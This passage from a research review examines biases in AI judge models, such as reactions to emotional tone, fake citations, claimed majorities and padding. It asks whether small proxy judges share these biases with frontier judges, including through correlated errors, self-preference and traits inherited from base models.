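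To estimate the size of the effect, a team needs some verdicts from the frontier judge on the kind of pairs it will be judging. A fairer comparison would use pairs that are about equally hard for each judge. The team could repeat each unaltered prompt several times, select the pairs on which each judge is about equally undecided, and add the cue to those. If the small judge still reacted more strongly, it would have a stronger bias, not just more close calls.

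## Whether large judges are biased in the same direction

A cue can move a judge's verdicts toward or away from the answer that carries it. The order and length effects in the previous section mostly shrink as judges get stronger. The effects of emotional tone and fake citations have not shrunk, and both cues usually move frontier judges' verdicts away from the answer. Claims of majority support and famous model names move several small judges' verdicts toward the answer but have little effect on most frontier judges.

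### A test with cues on either answer

The most detailed evidence comes from Lukassen and colleagues, who tested 15 judges in October 2026. Seven of them write text. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o represent the judges of 2024, and GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and the open-weight Qwen3.8-27B are from 2026. The other eight are typed decision models. Every judge received the same 15,195 requests: 972 original prompts, each sent twice, and 13,251 altered ones.

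The questions come from the 2024 test set by Ye and colleagues. In the tests of tone and padding, both answers reach the correct result, and the worse one is only less clear and coherent. Most other tests use ordinary user requests with a preferred and a rejected answer. Ye and colleagues padded only the worse answer, and in their published example of a fake citation, the citation is also on the worse answer. Lukassen and colleagues added versions with the padding or the citation on the better answer.

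The table shows how many judges have a bias in each test, meaning an excess clearly above 5 verdicts in 100.

| Test | Decision models (of 8) | 2026 text judges (of 5) | 2024 text judges (of 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional tone, either answer | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Fake citation, better answer | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| Fake citation, worse answer | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Answer order | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Claimed majority for the worse answer | 5 | 0 | 1 |
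| Famous model name on the worse answer | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Padding, better answer | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Padding, worse answer | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Overlooked flaws in reasoning | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Irrelevant personal detail | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Note on a social identity | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Neutral note | 0 | 0 | 0 |

None of the 2026 text judges counts as biased by answer order, a claimed majority or a famous name, all biases that older judges showed. The evidence is weaker for claimed majorities, where only GPT-6.1 Sol is clearly below the 5-verdict margin and the results for the other four are unclear.

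The next table shows the direction of the bias as the change, in percentage points, in the share of verdicts for the answer with the cue. A positive number means the cue makes the judge more likely to choose that answer.

| Judge | Tone (better) | Citation (worse) | Citation (better) | Padding (better) | Majority (worse) | Famous name (worse) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | −16 | +12 | +6 | +9 | +17 | +1 |
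| GPT-4o | −61 | −13 | −14 | −4 | 0 | +2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −70 | −22 | −38 | −10 | +9 | −3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −68 | −22 | −36 | −18 | +5 | +10 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −60 | −14 | −39 | −11 | +7 | +1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −55 | −19 | −36 | −12 | +8 | +1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −77 | −36 | −32 | −19 | +1 | −1 |
| *Decision models* | | | | | | |
| Kev-4B | −76 | −12 | −21 | −9 | +18 | +13 |
| Tev1 4B | −51 | −15 | −24 | −3 | +4 | +13 |
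| Clef Flash | −45 | −6 | −3 | +5 | +12 | +4 |
| Solar Decide | −47 | −10 | −16 | 0 | +6 | +9 |
| D1 | −70 | −19 | −29 | −14 | +5 | +2 |
| Jev | −73 | −13 | −30 | −9 | +22 | +1 |
| Clef | −58 | −17 | −34 | −6 | +27 | +3 |
| Perplexity Decider | −59 | −16 | −38 | −1 | +26 | +2 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo favors padded answers, but all five text judges from 2026 penalize them. This seems to conflict with the RM-Bench results in the previous section, where frontier judges did worse when the wrong answer was the more elaborate one. Haiku 5.5 shows both patterns, so differences between models can't fully explain the conflict. The padding in this test consists of redundant phrases, while RM-Bench's elaborate answers add detail and formatting. The same judge can evidently favor detail and penalize repetition, so its "length bias" has no single direction.

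### Emotional tone

For the tone test, GPT-4-Turbo rewrote answers to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful without changing their content. One angry answer about car prices includes the line "Do I have to spell it out for you?" but still gives the correct total.

When the better answer had such a tone, the median decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. The median 2026 text judge's accuracy fell from 97% to 30%, and GPT-6.1 Sol's from 94% to 18%. GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy fell the least, from 87% to 71%. When the worse answer had the tone, accuracy hardly changed, because nearly all judges already preferred the better answer.

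Negative emotions changed the most verdicts. For the median 2026 text judge, rewriting the better answer to sound angry changed 80% of verdicts, compared with 76% for fearful, 75% for sad and 44% for cheerful.

*To Jev or Not to Jev* also tested other frontier judges with the three negative tones applied to the better answer. The table shows the share of verdicts that changed.

| Judge | Angry | Fearful | Sad |
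|---|---|---|---|
| Kev-4B | 60% | 86% | 93% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 69% | 82% | 79% |
| GPT-5.6, no reasoning | 91% | 82% | 79% |
| GPT-5.6, reasoning | 86% | 78% | 69% |
| Opus 5.5, reasoning | 91% | 71% | 58% |

Emotion in an answer also affects large judges and judges that reason. Anger had a much larger effect on Opus 5.5 than on Kev-4B, while sadness had a smaller one. These figures count changes in either direction. But the 2026 text judges in Lukassen and colleagues' test preferred the better answer in at least 94% of these pairs before the rewrite, so almost any reversal must be a move away from the emotional answer.

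*Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (November 2026) measured the direction of bias in six more judges. Three are diffusion models, which refine a whole block of text at once, and three are conventional models, which write one word after another. Two of the six, Mercury 2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, are closed, and the other four are open-weight models with 25 to 120 billion parameters. Across the panel, 97% of changed verdicts moved away from an emotional rewrite, as cited earlier. All six judges showed this pattern, so it does not depend on how a model generates text. However, all six are larger than the judges in BiasScope.

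Part of this aversion may be reasonable, because the original answers differ mainly in clarity and coherence, and an outburst can make an explanation less clear. *To Jev or Not to Jev* checked the rewrites by having GPT-5.6 and Opus 5.5 compare each one with its original. Keeping only the rewrites whose final answer and substance both models considered unchanged moved the results by a few points at most. This rules out changed facts as the main explanation, although both models were also judges in the test. It does not rule out a loss of clarity. Separating that from a dislike of outbursts would require rewrites that are as clear as the originals.

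The close-call model in the previous section doesn't explain the effect of tone. In that model, a cue flips a verdict only when the judge rates the two answers nearly equal. Lukassen and colleagues checked this with the decision models, which give a probability for each verdict. In most tests, the cue reversed only 3% of the verdicts that had a probability above 90%. An emotional tone on the better answer reversed about half of such verdicts. A judge can therefore be accurate and confident on the original pairs and still fail when the tone changes.

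### Fake citations

Lukassen and colleagues tested 15 judges, and only GPT-3.5 Turbo moved toward answers with fake citations. The other 14, ranging from the 4-billion-parameter Kev-4B to GPT-6.1 Sol, moved away from them. GPT-3.5 Turbo would be a misleading proxy for a current frontier judge, while Kev-4B would at least show the right direction of bias.

Made-up sources also change many of the strongest judges' verdicts. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, adding a made-up book reference to the worse answer changed 31% of Opus 5.5's verdicts, and a made-up web address changed 27%. For Kev-4B, the figures were 24% and 17%. The test also included invented quotations, but only 6% of those versions passed the content check, so their results are unreliable.

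Chance may account for some of the gap between the two models, because the test did not subtract the changes that occur on a plain repeat. Lukassen and colleagues did subtract them, and with the citation on the worse answer, Kev-4B's remaining excess was 15 points, slightly above the median of 12 for the 2026 text judges. With the citation on the better answer, the excess was 22 points for Kev-4B and 26 to 35 for the 2026 text judges. So frontier judges react about as strongly as a small decision model when the citation is on the worse answer, and more strongly when it is on the better one.

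The six judges in *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* were biased in the same direction, with 89% of changed verdicts moving away from the cited answer. Citations and emotional tone were also the two cues that affected these judges most. On average, they kept 71% of their verdicts in the citation test and 72% in the tone test, compared with at least 82% in each of the six other tests where the cue should not change the verdict.

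Lukassen and colleagues discovered that most citations in the file released by Ye and colleagues belong to other questions. The diffusion study and *To Jev or Not to Jev* both used released citations, so some of the judges may have correctly penalized citations on the wrong topic. Lukassen and colleagues generated new citations to match the answers and still found the aversion to citations, so mismatched citations can't be the whole explanation.

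But even the new citations are made up, and some are absurd. One attributes to Nelson Mandela a comment on the last step in a young bird's departure from its nest. A careful human judge might also mark down an answer for this, so whether the aversion is a bias or sound judgment depends on how judges react to real citations, which none of these studies tested. The direction of a judge's preference still matters to a team that uses a proxy, because it determines which answers lose.

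*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) hints that newer judges can favor answers that have authority written into the text. The false answers included invented studies, institutions and scholarly language, while the correct answers were left plain. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the correct answer in 79% of cases, the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B in 71% and Gemma 4 26B in only 51%. A judge strongly biased against such material should have picked the correct answers easily.

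Gemma 4 26B was also one of the six judges in *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, where its verdicts shifted away from cited answers. The same model may therefore penalize an answer for a reference attached to its end, yet accept a false claim that seems to come from a university. However, Yin and colleagues do not report accuracy on the same questions without the cue. The questions concern common misconceptions, so Gemma may have accepted some of the false answers even without it.

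Yin and colleagues also added a warning about authority bias to the judges' prompt, which raised Gemma's accuracy to 75% and Opus 4.6's to 91%. This is consistent with the judges having favored answers that cited an authority, but it doesn't prove it. The citations appeared only in false answers, so a warning that made the judges less likely to accept any cited answer would also have raised their accuracy.

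### Claimed majorities and famous names

The majority test followed the two answers with a one-sentence claim that 60, 70, 80 or 90% of people preferred the worse one. The name test labeled the worse answer with the name of a strong current model, such as GPT-5.6, and the better answer with the name of an old model, such as Llama-2-7B.

A claim that a majority favored an answer moved GPT-3.5 Turbo and most decision models toward that answer. It moved Clef by 27 points and Jev by 22. Every decision model changed more verdicts when the claimed majority was 90% than when it was 60%. Four of the five 2026 text judges moved in the same direction, but only by 5 to 9 points, and GPT-6.1 Sol moved by 1 point. In one reply, Sonnet 5.5 dismissed the claim, writing that "popularity is not a measure of accuracy".

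Both 4-billion-parameter decision models shifted their verdicts 13 points toward famous names. The verdicts of four of the 2026 text judges barely changed, while Haiku 5.5's moved 10 points toward the famous name. GPT-3.5 Turbo's excess was 10 points, but its net movement toward the famous name was only 1 point, so the names changed its verdicts without pushing them consistently in either direction. It is therefore unclear whether this bias has the same direction in a frontier judge.

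For these two cues, a small judge is usually biased in the same direction as a large one or not biased at all, but its bias can be much stronger. For example, Kev-4B has a strong majority bias, but GPT-6.1 Sol does not have one of similar strength. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, text addressed to the grader similarly misleads some small judges but barely affects frontier ones.

### Decision models and the model they came from

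The small judges in these comparisons are mostly decision models, which differ from frontier judges in more than size. Developers usually make them by training an ordinary language model further to return probabilities. These models give no explanation and receive the question in a different format. Any of these changes could create or remove a bias.

Clef and Perplexity Decider show the effect of these changes with size held constant, because their developers built both on Qwen3.8-27B, which was also tested as a text judge. Both models kept its aversion to emotional tone and fake citations. Adding an emotional tone to the better answer moved Qwen3.8-27B by −70 points and the two models built on it by −58 and −59. Adding a fake citation to the better answer moved Qwen3.8-27B and Perplexity Decider by −38 points and Clef by −34.

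The majority bias was weaker in the base model, Qwen3.8-27B. A claimed majority changed 6 in 100 of its verdicts beyond chance, compared with 27 of Clef's and 26 of Perplexity Decider's. Since all three have 27 billion parameters, size can't explain the difference. Swapping the answers changed nearly the same share of Clef's and Qwen3.8-27B's verdicts (13.9% and 14.8%). Clef's order bias beyond chance is larger only because Qwen3.8-27B changes more verdicts at random.

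Lukassen and colleagues can't tell which part of the conversion caused the majority bias, but they did test the request format. Their main test put the question, both answers and the claimed majority in a single block of text, and the claim changed 27% of Clef's verdicts. When they put the same words into separate fields, it changed only 7%. For Perplexity Decider, the drop was much smaller, from 26% to 20%. A strong majority bias in a small decision model may therefore partly reflect the layout of the request.

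Qwen3.8-27B is a better test of what an open-weight text judge can predict. Its biases on tone, citations, padding and majorities are in the same direction as those of all four closed judges from 2026. But it is much newer than the 1.5-billion-parameter model behind JudgeBench-Pro's list of biases, and 18 times the size. The study included no recent text judge with fewer than 27 billion parameters.

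The direction of a bias needs to be tested in each proxy. Clef Flash, with 9 billion parameters, shifts toward padded answers, while its larger relative Clef and all the 2026 text judges shift away from the better answer when it is padded.

### What BiasScope can detect

Like JudgeBench-Pro, BiasScope's search puts the cue only on the rejected answer, so it can detect that a cue attracts a judge but never that the cue puts it off. Let d_r be the change in the share of verdicts for the rejected answer when it carries the cue, and d_c the change for the chosen answer when that one carries the cue. Then

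change in error rate, cue on the rejected answer = d_r

change in error rate, cue on the chosen answer = −d_c

BiasScope measures only d_r and keeps a candidate only if d_r is positive. When a judge penalizes the cue, d_r is negative, so the search discards the candidate even if the judge would make many errors with the cue on the chosen answer.

The citation results from Lukassen and colleagues show how much this matters. The table gives error rates.

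| Judge | No citation | On the worse answer | On the better answer | Would BiasScope's rule accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 41% | 53% | 35% | yes |
| GPT-4o | 38% | 25% | 52% | no |
| Kev-4B | 37% | 25% | 58% | no |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 33% | 11% | 70% | no |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 29% | 10% | 65% | no |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 41% | 6% | 73% | no |

By BiasScope's rule, GPT-6.1 Sol has no citation bias. It picks the better answer almost every time when a fake citation is added to the worse one, but picks the worse answer nearly three times out of four when the citation is added to the better one. Of the 15 judges in the study, only GPT-3.5 Turbo would count as having citation bias under the rule.

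Counting falls in the error rate as well as rises would help with citations, but it would not be enough in general. When the cue is on the rejected answer, the error rate can't fall by more than its starting value, so the stronger the judge, the less the test can reveal about its dislikes. GPT-6 Astra, with a 7% error rate on JudgeBench, can improve by 7 points at most, however strongly it dislikes the cue. In the tone test, an emotional tone on the worse answer lowered GPT-6.1 Sol's error rate from 6% to 2%, which would be easy to overlook, while the same tone on the better answer raised it to 82%.

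BiasScope can find a judge's dislike of a feature as a preference for the opposite when every answer has that feature to some degree, as with length or complexity. For example, it could find a dislike of padding by having the teacher shorten the rejected answers. Its lists do contain opposites of this kind, such as "simplification bias" and "complexity bias". The approach fails for features that most answers lack, such as anger or fake citations, because the teacher can't make a wrong answer more attractive by removing something it doesn't contain.

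The one-sided test affects claims about transfer in two ways. If the proxy and the frontier judge both penalize a cue, the search misses their shared bias, so the test doesn't count this agreement as transfer. If the proxy favors the cue but the frontier judge penalizes it, the search finds the proxy's bias, but a retest with the cue on rejected answers makes the frontier judge appear unaffected, which hides its bias against the cue.

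The same gap could make a remedy harmful. Lai and colleagues trained two small judges on pairs with the discovered cues in the rejected answers, which teaches a judge to penalize those cues. This makes sense for a judge that favors the cues. A judge that already penalizes them would probably learn to penalize them more, and a test with the cues only in rejected answers would count this as an improvement.

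To detect bias both for and against a cue, BiasScope would also have to rewrite the chosen answers and count how often the judge picks the answer with the cue, whichever answer that is. This would double the number of verdicts per candidate from 620 to 1,240. It would also require a new check that the rewrites don't damage correct answers. If a rewrite does, a good judge should change its verdict, and that change can be mistaken for an aversion to the cue.

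## Shared errors and family-specific preferences

Recent cheap judges and larger ones that share a bias tend to change their verdicts on the same items, though sharing a bias doesn't guarantee this. They also make many of the same mistakes when no biasing cue has been added. But some preferences depend on a judge's own writing style, training or base model. These preferences vary between model families, so searching for biases in a small model from one family can miss those of a closed model from another.

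### The same wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the mistakes of more than 350 models on multiple-choice questions. They used answers from two public leaderboards: Helm, with 71 models, many of them closed, and HuggingFace, with 349 open models. For each pair of models, they calculated

agreement = (questions on which both give the same wrong answer) / (questions that both get wrong)

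The measure leaves out correct answers because two accurate models agree on most questions simply by being right.

When both models in a pair answered a Helm question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question has three wrong options, so random choices among them would match a third of the time. On HuggingFace, where most questions have nine wrong options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices. Two related Llama models on Helm agreed 97% of the time. A Google model and one from the company Writer also gave the same wrong answer almost every time, although Kim and colleagues know of no public link between them.

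In a regression on pairs of models, sharing a developer adds 2 points to agreement on Helm and 7 on HuggingFace, and sharing a base architecture adds another 8 on HuggingFace. Accuracy also affects agreement, even between unrelated models. The table shows the agreement that the published coefficients predict for two models from different developers. "Strong" and "weak" mean one standard deviation above and below average accuracy.

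| Pair of models | Helm | HuggingFace |
|---|---|---|
| Strong and strong | 74% | 45% |
| Strong and weak | 58% | 38% |
| Weak and weak | 52% | 39% |

A strong model therefore shares more of its wrong answers with another strong model than with a weak one, which is a reason to avoid very weak proxies.

Some of this agreement may come from the questions. Strong models fail mostly on hard questions, where one wrong option may be especially tempting. They are also marked wrong on questions with a mistake in the answer key, where they agree because both are right. The measure doesn't work for pairwise verdicts, because there is only one wrong choice and two mistaken judges always agree.

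### Confident errors of a cheap judge

In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) looked for shared errors in judging itself. Their judges used written criteria to grade essays, chatbot replies and other texts that human raters had also graded. One of the cheap judges was Perplexity Decider, the 27-billion-parameter open-weight decision model.

The researchers took the Decider's 12 most confident errors from each of seven sets of texts, 84 in total. They then looked up the grades that three inexpensive language models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) had given the same items. Of these 252 grades, 218 (86.5%) repeated the Decider's error.

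If the errors were independent, the expected share would be 47.9%. This figure is based on how often each language model gave the same wrong grade on other items with the same criterion and the same human grade, so it already accounts for general tendencies such as grading too strictly.

More expensive models from the same three companies repeated 79.8% of the Decider's confident errors, compared with an expected 47.8%. The inexpensive models repeated 96.0% of the confident errors made by Jev, the other decision model in the study, and the more expensive models repeated 94.8%. However, the study did not include a flagship such as GPT-5.6 Sol, and two of the three more expensive models were older than their cheaper counterparts.

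Confident errors also overlap more than others. For Jev, overlap exceeded the expected share by 46 points in the sample of confident errors, compared with 19 to 34 points across all errors on six of the seven sets. The Decider's results had one exception, a set of essays by language learners, where the language models repeated its grades no more often than expected. They still erred in the same direction on all 36 grades, but 20 of those grades were even further from the human grade than the Decider's.

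An "error" here means a disagreement with the human grade. On the sets with several raters, the raters disagreed among themselves about 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors. In many of these cases, the judges may share a defensible reading of the criterion. But rater disagreement can't explain the shared errors on the other ten items.

This overlap limits a common way to save money, in which a cheap judge passes its uncertain verdicts to a better one. When Rao and Callison-Burch simulated this method with Jev and the inexpensive language models, the method never beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points, partly because the second judge often made the same mistakes as the first. The same overlap helps a team that wants to use the cheap judge as a proxy.

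### Cues that change the same verdicts

The errors above occurred without an added cue. Lukassen and colleagues also checked whether cues change the same verdicts in the eight decision models and the five text judges from 2026. When a cue flipped the verdict of a judge of one kind, it flipped the same verdict in a judge of the other kind 27% of the time, compared with 10% when the first judge's verdict did not change. For two text judges, the figures were 30% and 10%, so decision models overlap with text judges almost as much as text judges overlap with one another.

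The overlap depends on the cue. The table shows how often a judge of one kind changes its verdict when a judge of the other kind does, and how often when it doesn't.

| Cue | Other judge flips | Other judge does not flip |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional tone, either answer | 75% | 12% |
| Fake citation, better answer | 44% | 25% |
| Padding, better answer | 34% | 9% |
| Fake citation, worse answer | 33% | 16% |
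| Answer order | 23% | 12% |
| Claimed majority | 21% | 12% |
| Famous model name | 14% | 8% |
| Irrelevant personal detail | 10% | 6% |

The design of the tone test explains much of the contrast in the first row. Half of its prompts applied the tone to the worse answer, which flipped almost no verdicts in any judge. Even if judges otherwise flipped independently, the published medians would imply figures of roughly 67% and 17%. The padding test avoids this problem because it had only one version.

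Lukassen and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that estimates how prone each prompt is to flip verdicts, separately for decision models and text judges. The two sets of estimates correlate at 0.95, which is compatible with an overlap of only 27%, as an invented example shows. Suppose one-fifth of the prompts flip any judge with a probability of 40%, and the rest with a probability of 5%. If two judges had exactly these tendencies, the second would flip on 28% of the prompts where the first did and 10% of those where it did not.

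So when one proxy judge flips its verdict on a prompt, that is only weak evidence that the frontier judge's verdict needs rechecking. Flips by several proxy judges on the same prompt would be stronger evidence.

It is less clear why some prompts affect so many judges. Lukassen and colleagues suggest that the items in the tone test may be hard for any model, or that the rewrites may change more than the tone. Only human judgments of the same items could show which explanation is right.

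### Matching a proxy on accuracy

The cheap judges in these two studies are not much less accurate than the language models they overlap with. In Rao and Callison-Burch's study, the Decider was significantly less accurate than a language model in only 5 of 27 comparisons and significantly more accurate in 8. On Lukassen and colleagues' ordinary user requests, the decision models picked the better answer 65–78% of the time, the 2026 text judges 72–80%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo 56%. GPT-3.5 Turbo also moved toward fake citations, while all the other judges moved away from them.

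The more accurate decision models have biases more like those of the text judges. For each decision model, Lukassen and colleagues ranked the twelve tests by the size of the model's bias and correlated this ranking with that of the typical 2026 text judge. The table shows the three highest and three lowest correlations, along with each model's accuracy on user requests.

| Decision model | Accuracy | Correlation with text judges |
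|---|---|---|
| Jev | 78% | 0.87 |
| Perplexity Decider | 75% | 0.81 |
| Clef | 75% | 0.80 |
| Solar Decide | 67% | 0.49 |
| Clef Flash | 65% | 0.45 |
| Tev1 4B | 66% | 0.38 |

Together with the regression by Kim and colleagues, this suggests choosing a proxy about as accurate as the frontier judge on the relevant questions, rather than the smallest model available. This is an inference from separate studies, none of which tested it directly. The JudgeBench-Pro results are consistent with it. GPT-4o, whose error rate on JudgeBench is close to Qwen3-32B's, shared far more of Qwen3-32B's errors than the much more accurate Doubao did.

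The inference could still be mistaken, because accuracy tends to rise with size and size might be what matters. Clef and the Decider are at least three times the size of Clef Flash and Tev1. Models with similar accuracy can also respond differently to the same cue. The Decider is about as accurate as its base model, Qwen3.8-27B, but has a much stronger majority bias.

Qwen3.5-4B's results on JudgeBench suggest that a small judge may need to reason to come close to a frontier judge's accuracy on hard questions. To test the inference directly, one could take several judges of the same size but different accuracy and count how many of their flips a frontier judge shares.

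### Self-preference

Shared errors can make a judge favor related models even if it has no preference for their style. Kim and colleagues showed this by using one model's answers as the answer key for all the others. When the judge and another model made the same mistake, the judge marked the wrong answer as correct. Judges therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same developer, and underrated more accurate ones.

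On open-ended questions, self-preference is harder to separate from leniency. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, had five models answer the same prompts and then score all the answers, including their own. They used MT-Bench, with scores from 1 to 10, and MindEval, which simulates mental health support sessions and has scores from 1 to 5. They define a judge's bias toward a model as

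offset = judge's average score for the model − average score from all five judges

All judges score the same answers, so a model does not appear biased just because its answers are good. But a lenient judge has positive offsets for every model, so a fairer test compares a judge's offset for itself with its offsets for models of similar quality. The table makes this comparison for the three closed models, using the published averages.

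| Judge | MT-Bench: itself | MT-Bench: other two | MindEval: itself | MindEval: other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −0.05 | −0.63 | −0.17 | −0.30 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +1.13 | +1.00 | +0.06 | +0.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.09 | −0.15 | +0.41 | −0.54 |

Claude favored itself by almost a full point on MindEval's five-point scale but hardly at all on MT-Bench. GPT-5.2 showed a clear self-preference only on MT-Bench, and Gemini showed little on either. A team can't assume that a judge's self-preference on one task will hold on another, let alone that it will transfer to another model.

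The small open-weight judge in the panel, Qwen 2.5 7B, tied itself for first place on MT-Bench, although the panel as a whole ranked it last. Zhu and colleagues call this consistent with self-preference, but Qwen ranked itself last on MindEval. Qwen also gave all five models MT-Bench scores between 7.87 and 8.02, so it may have been unable to tell them apart. A judge that scores all models alike will overrate the weakest one, which in this case was Qwen.

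The offsets also can't reveal a preference that all five judges share, because it raises the panel's average as well.

### Preferences learned from another model's verdicts

A judge can acquire another model's self-preference through training. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained the open-weight Mistral-7B on verdicts by GPT-4. They then tested it on pairs in which GPT-4 had written one of the two answers. Human raters preferred GPT-4's answer in 62.8% of the pairs, and the trained judge preferred it in about 75%.

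To isolate the effect of GPT-4's verdicts, the researchers trained a second copy on GPT-3.5's verdicts on the same answers. They compared the two copies on pairs where GPT-4 had written a deliberately flawed answer and another model had written a good one. The table shows how often each copy picked the good answer, for two training datasets.

| Training data | GPT-3.5 verdicts | GPT-4 verdicts |
|---|---|---|
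| AutoJ-pairwise | 26.9% | 18.2% |
| AutoJ-pairwise, only where both models agreed | 23.0% | 18.0% |
| Preference Collection | 31.4% | 25.3% |
| Preference Collection, only where both models agreed | 32.0% | 24.7% |

Training on GPT-4's verdicts made the judge more likely to choose GPT-4's flawed answers. But a copy of the judge trained on GPT-3.5's verdicts also chose them most of the time, so only part of the failure comes from GPT-4's own preference.

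In the rows limited to shared verdicts, both copies learned from the same verdicts, and only the written explanations differed. A gap remained in both collections, so the explanations must transmit some of the preference. Compared with the rows where verdicts could differ, the gap fell from 8.7 to 5.0 points for AutoJ-pairwise but grew from 6.1 to 7.3 for Preference Collection. Liu and colleagues conclude that the verdicts contribute as well because the gap was smaller when they were identical, but this was true only for AutoJ-pairwise.

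One of GPT-4's explanations included praise for citations and depth of reasoning, which are typical of GPT-4's own answers. In another example, the trained judge rewarded vivid, knowledgeable writing but overlooked that the answer was off topic.

### Preferences inherited from the base model

Developers usually build reward models by training an existing language model on human preferences. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found that reward models keep some of their base model's values. They collected reward models' scores for one-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A reward model built on Google's Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, while one built on Meta's Llama scored variants of "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

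Across ten leading reward models, those based on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, and those based on Gemma to words about relationships. The underlying language models showed the same difference in how likely they were to produce these words, even before instruction training.

In all 21 comparisons between Llama models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and Gemma models with 2 to 27 billion, the Llama model leaned more toward "Freedom" and the Gemma model more toward "Love", and the gap generally grew with size. A small model would therefore show which way a larger model from the same family leans, but understate how strongly. But these results concern single words, and a judge comparing two long answers may rarely face such a choice.

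Models in the same family can also share a formatting bias. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied six reward models built on Llama-3.1-8B. It used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into simpler features, to find features that respond to Markdown formatting. Most were in the first few layers, and the features carried over from one reward model to another. Suppressing ten of them raised accuracy on the hardest RM-Bench pairs by an average of 7.3 points.

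Sun and colleagues explain that early layers stay similar to the base model during further training, while later layers change more. A team could therefore find formatting features in one Llama-based judge and look for them in another. The method also worked on a Gemma-based reward model, with a separate set of features, so the bias is not unique to Llama.

Some style preferences come from sources other than the base model. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reward models favor text that resembles the writing of particular language models. For each of 4,800 answers, the researchers calculated how much more likely a given language model was to produce it than other models were, and correlated this figure with the answer's reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but for individual language models they reached 0.2 to 0.4, some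 positive and some negative. The researchers suspect that these preferences come from the preference data, which contain many answers by Llama, Qwen and Gemma models.

### Why a proxy from another family misses these preferences

A closed judge might favor answers that sound like its own. A search like BiasScope starts from the proxy's mistakes, and a proxy from another family is not especially likely to make mistakes that favor the closed judge's style. Without such mistakes, the search has no examples from which to identify the bias. It might find that the proxy prefers its own style, but retesting the closed judge with the proxy's style would not reveal the closed judge's preference.

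The general hypothesis that judges favor their own writing can transfer. To test it on a closed judge, a team needs that judge's verdicts on its own answers and on answers of similar quality it didn't write. The *CyclicJudge* figures show that these verdicts need to come from the task at hand.

The method of Fein and colleagues does not avoid this problem, because it requires the probability that a model assigns to every word of a text, which outsiders can't obtain for most closed models. Fein and colleagues consider it plausible that reward models are also sensitive to the styles of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, but they could not check this.

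A proxy could pick up a closed judge's preferences by being trained on its verdicts, as Mistral-7B did with GPT-4's. The team would have to pay for those verdicts and still check which preferences the proxy had learned. It might instead use an open-weight model from the closed judge's developer, such as Google's Gemma for Gemini, but none of these studies tests whether those two share preferences.

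Family preferences can also distort the search for biases. BiasScope used a Qwen model to rewrite the rejected answers, and four of its seven judges were also Qwen models. A preference for Qwen's style could have raised the Qwen judges' error rates. It was probably not the main influence, since the rewrites misled LLaMA-3.1-8B more than Qwen2.5-7B.

### Possible causes of shared biases

Models from different families may share biases because they learned from similar preference data. The best evidence comes from an experiment by Christian and colleagues, who trained reward models based on Llama and Gemma on identical data. The gap in values between the two families narrowed during the first third of training and then stabilized. With about 100,000 preference pairs, it largely disappeared. But a Qwen-based reward model still differed from both after the same amount of training.

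Preference data may also explain why newer judges penalize padding. Fein and colleagues found that an older reward model favored long answers, while several newer ones penalized length so heavily that they sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. The newer models were trained on data selected to remove the preference for length, which apparently overcorrected. If the developers of closed judges made similar corrections, that would explain why all five text judges from 2026 penalize padding. Their training data are not public, so this remains a guess.

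Training on the outputs of frontier models, which Liu and colleagues showed can transmit a preference, is a second possible cause. It may have affected the Decider. According to Rao and Callison-Burch, the Decider's training code uses GPT-5.6 Sol, a sibling of GPT-5.6 Luna, to label synthetic examples. This could explain why Luna repeats the Decider's errors, but it can't easily explain why the Gemini and DeepSeek judges do. Even if Luna had repeated all 84 confident errors, those two would still have repeated at least 134 of a possible 168, or 80%. For the same explanation to apply, they would need a similar connection to OpenAI's models, which is possible but unproven.

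A third explanation is that judges rely on surface features when they can't tell which answer is correct. *Inside the Unfair Judge* provides some evidence of how this could happen. In judges from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, surface cues shifted the model's internal state in a direction specific to each type of bias. Adding this shift reproduced the biased scores on unaltered answers, and subtracting it restored normal scores on altered ones. The researchers measured the directions separately in each model, so the results do not show that different families process the cues in the same way.

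This explanation fits the finding that most cues mainly change verdicts the judge was unsure about. It would also explain why equally accurate judges overlap, since they are probably unsure about many of the same items. But it does not explain the effect of emotional tone, which also reverses confident verdicts. It also does not explain why GPT-3.5 Turbo moves toward fake citations while newer judges, including the small Kev-4B, move away from them.

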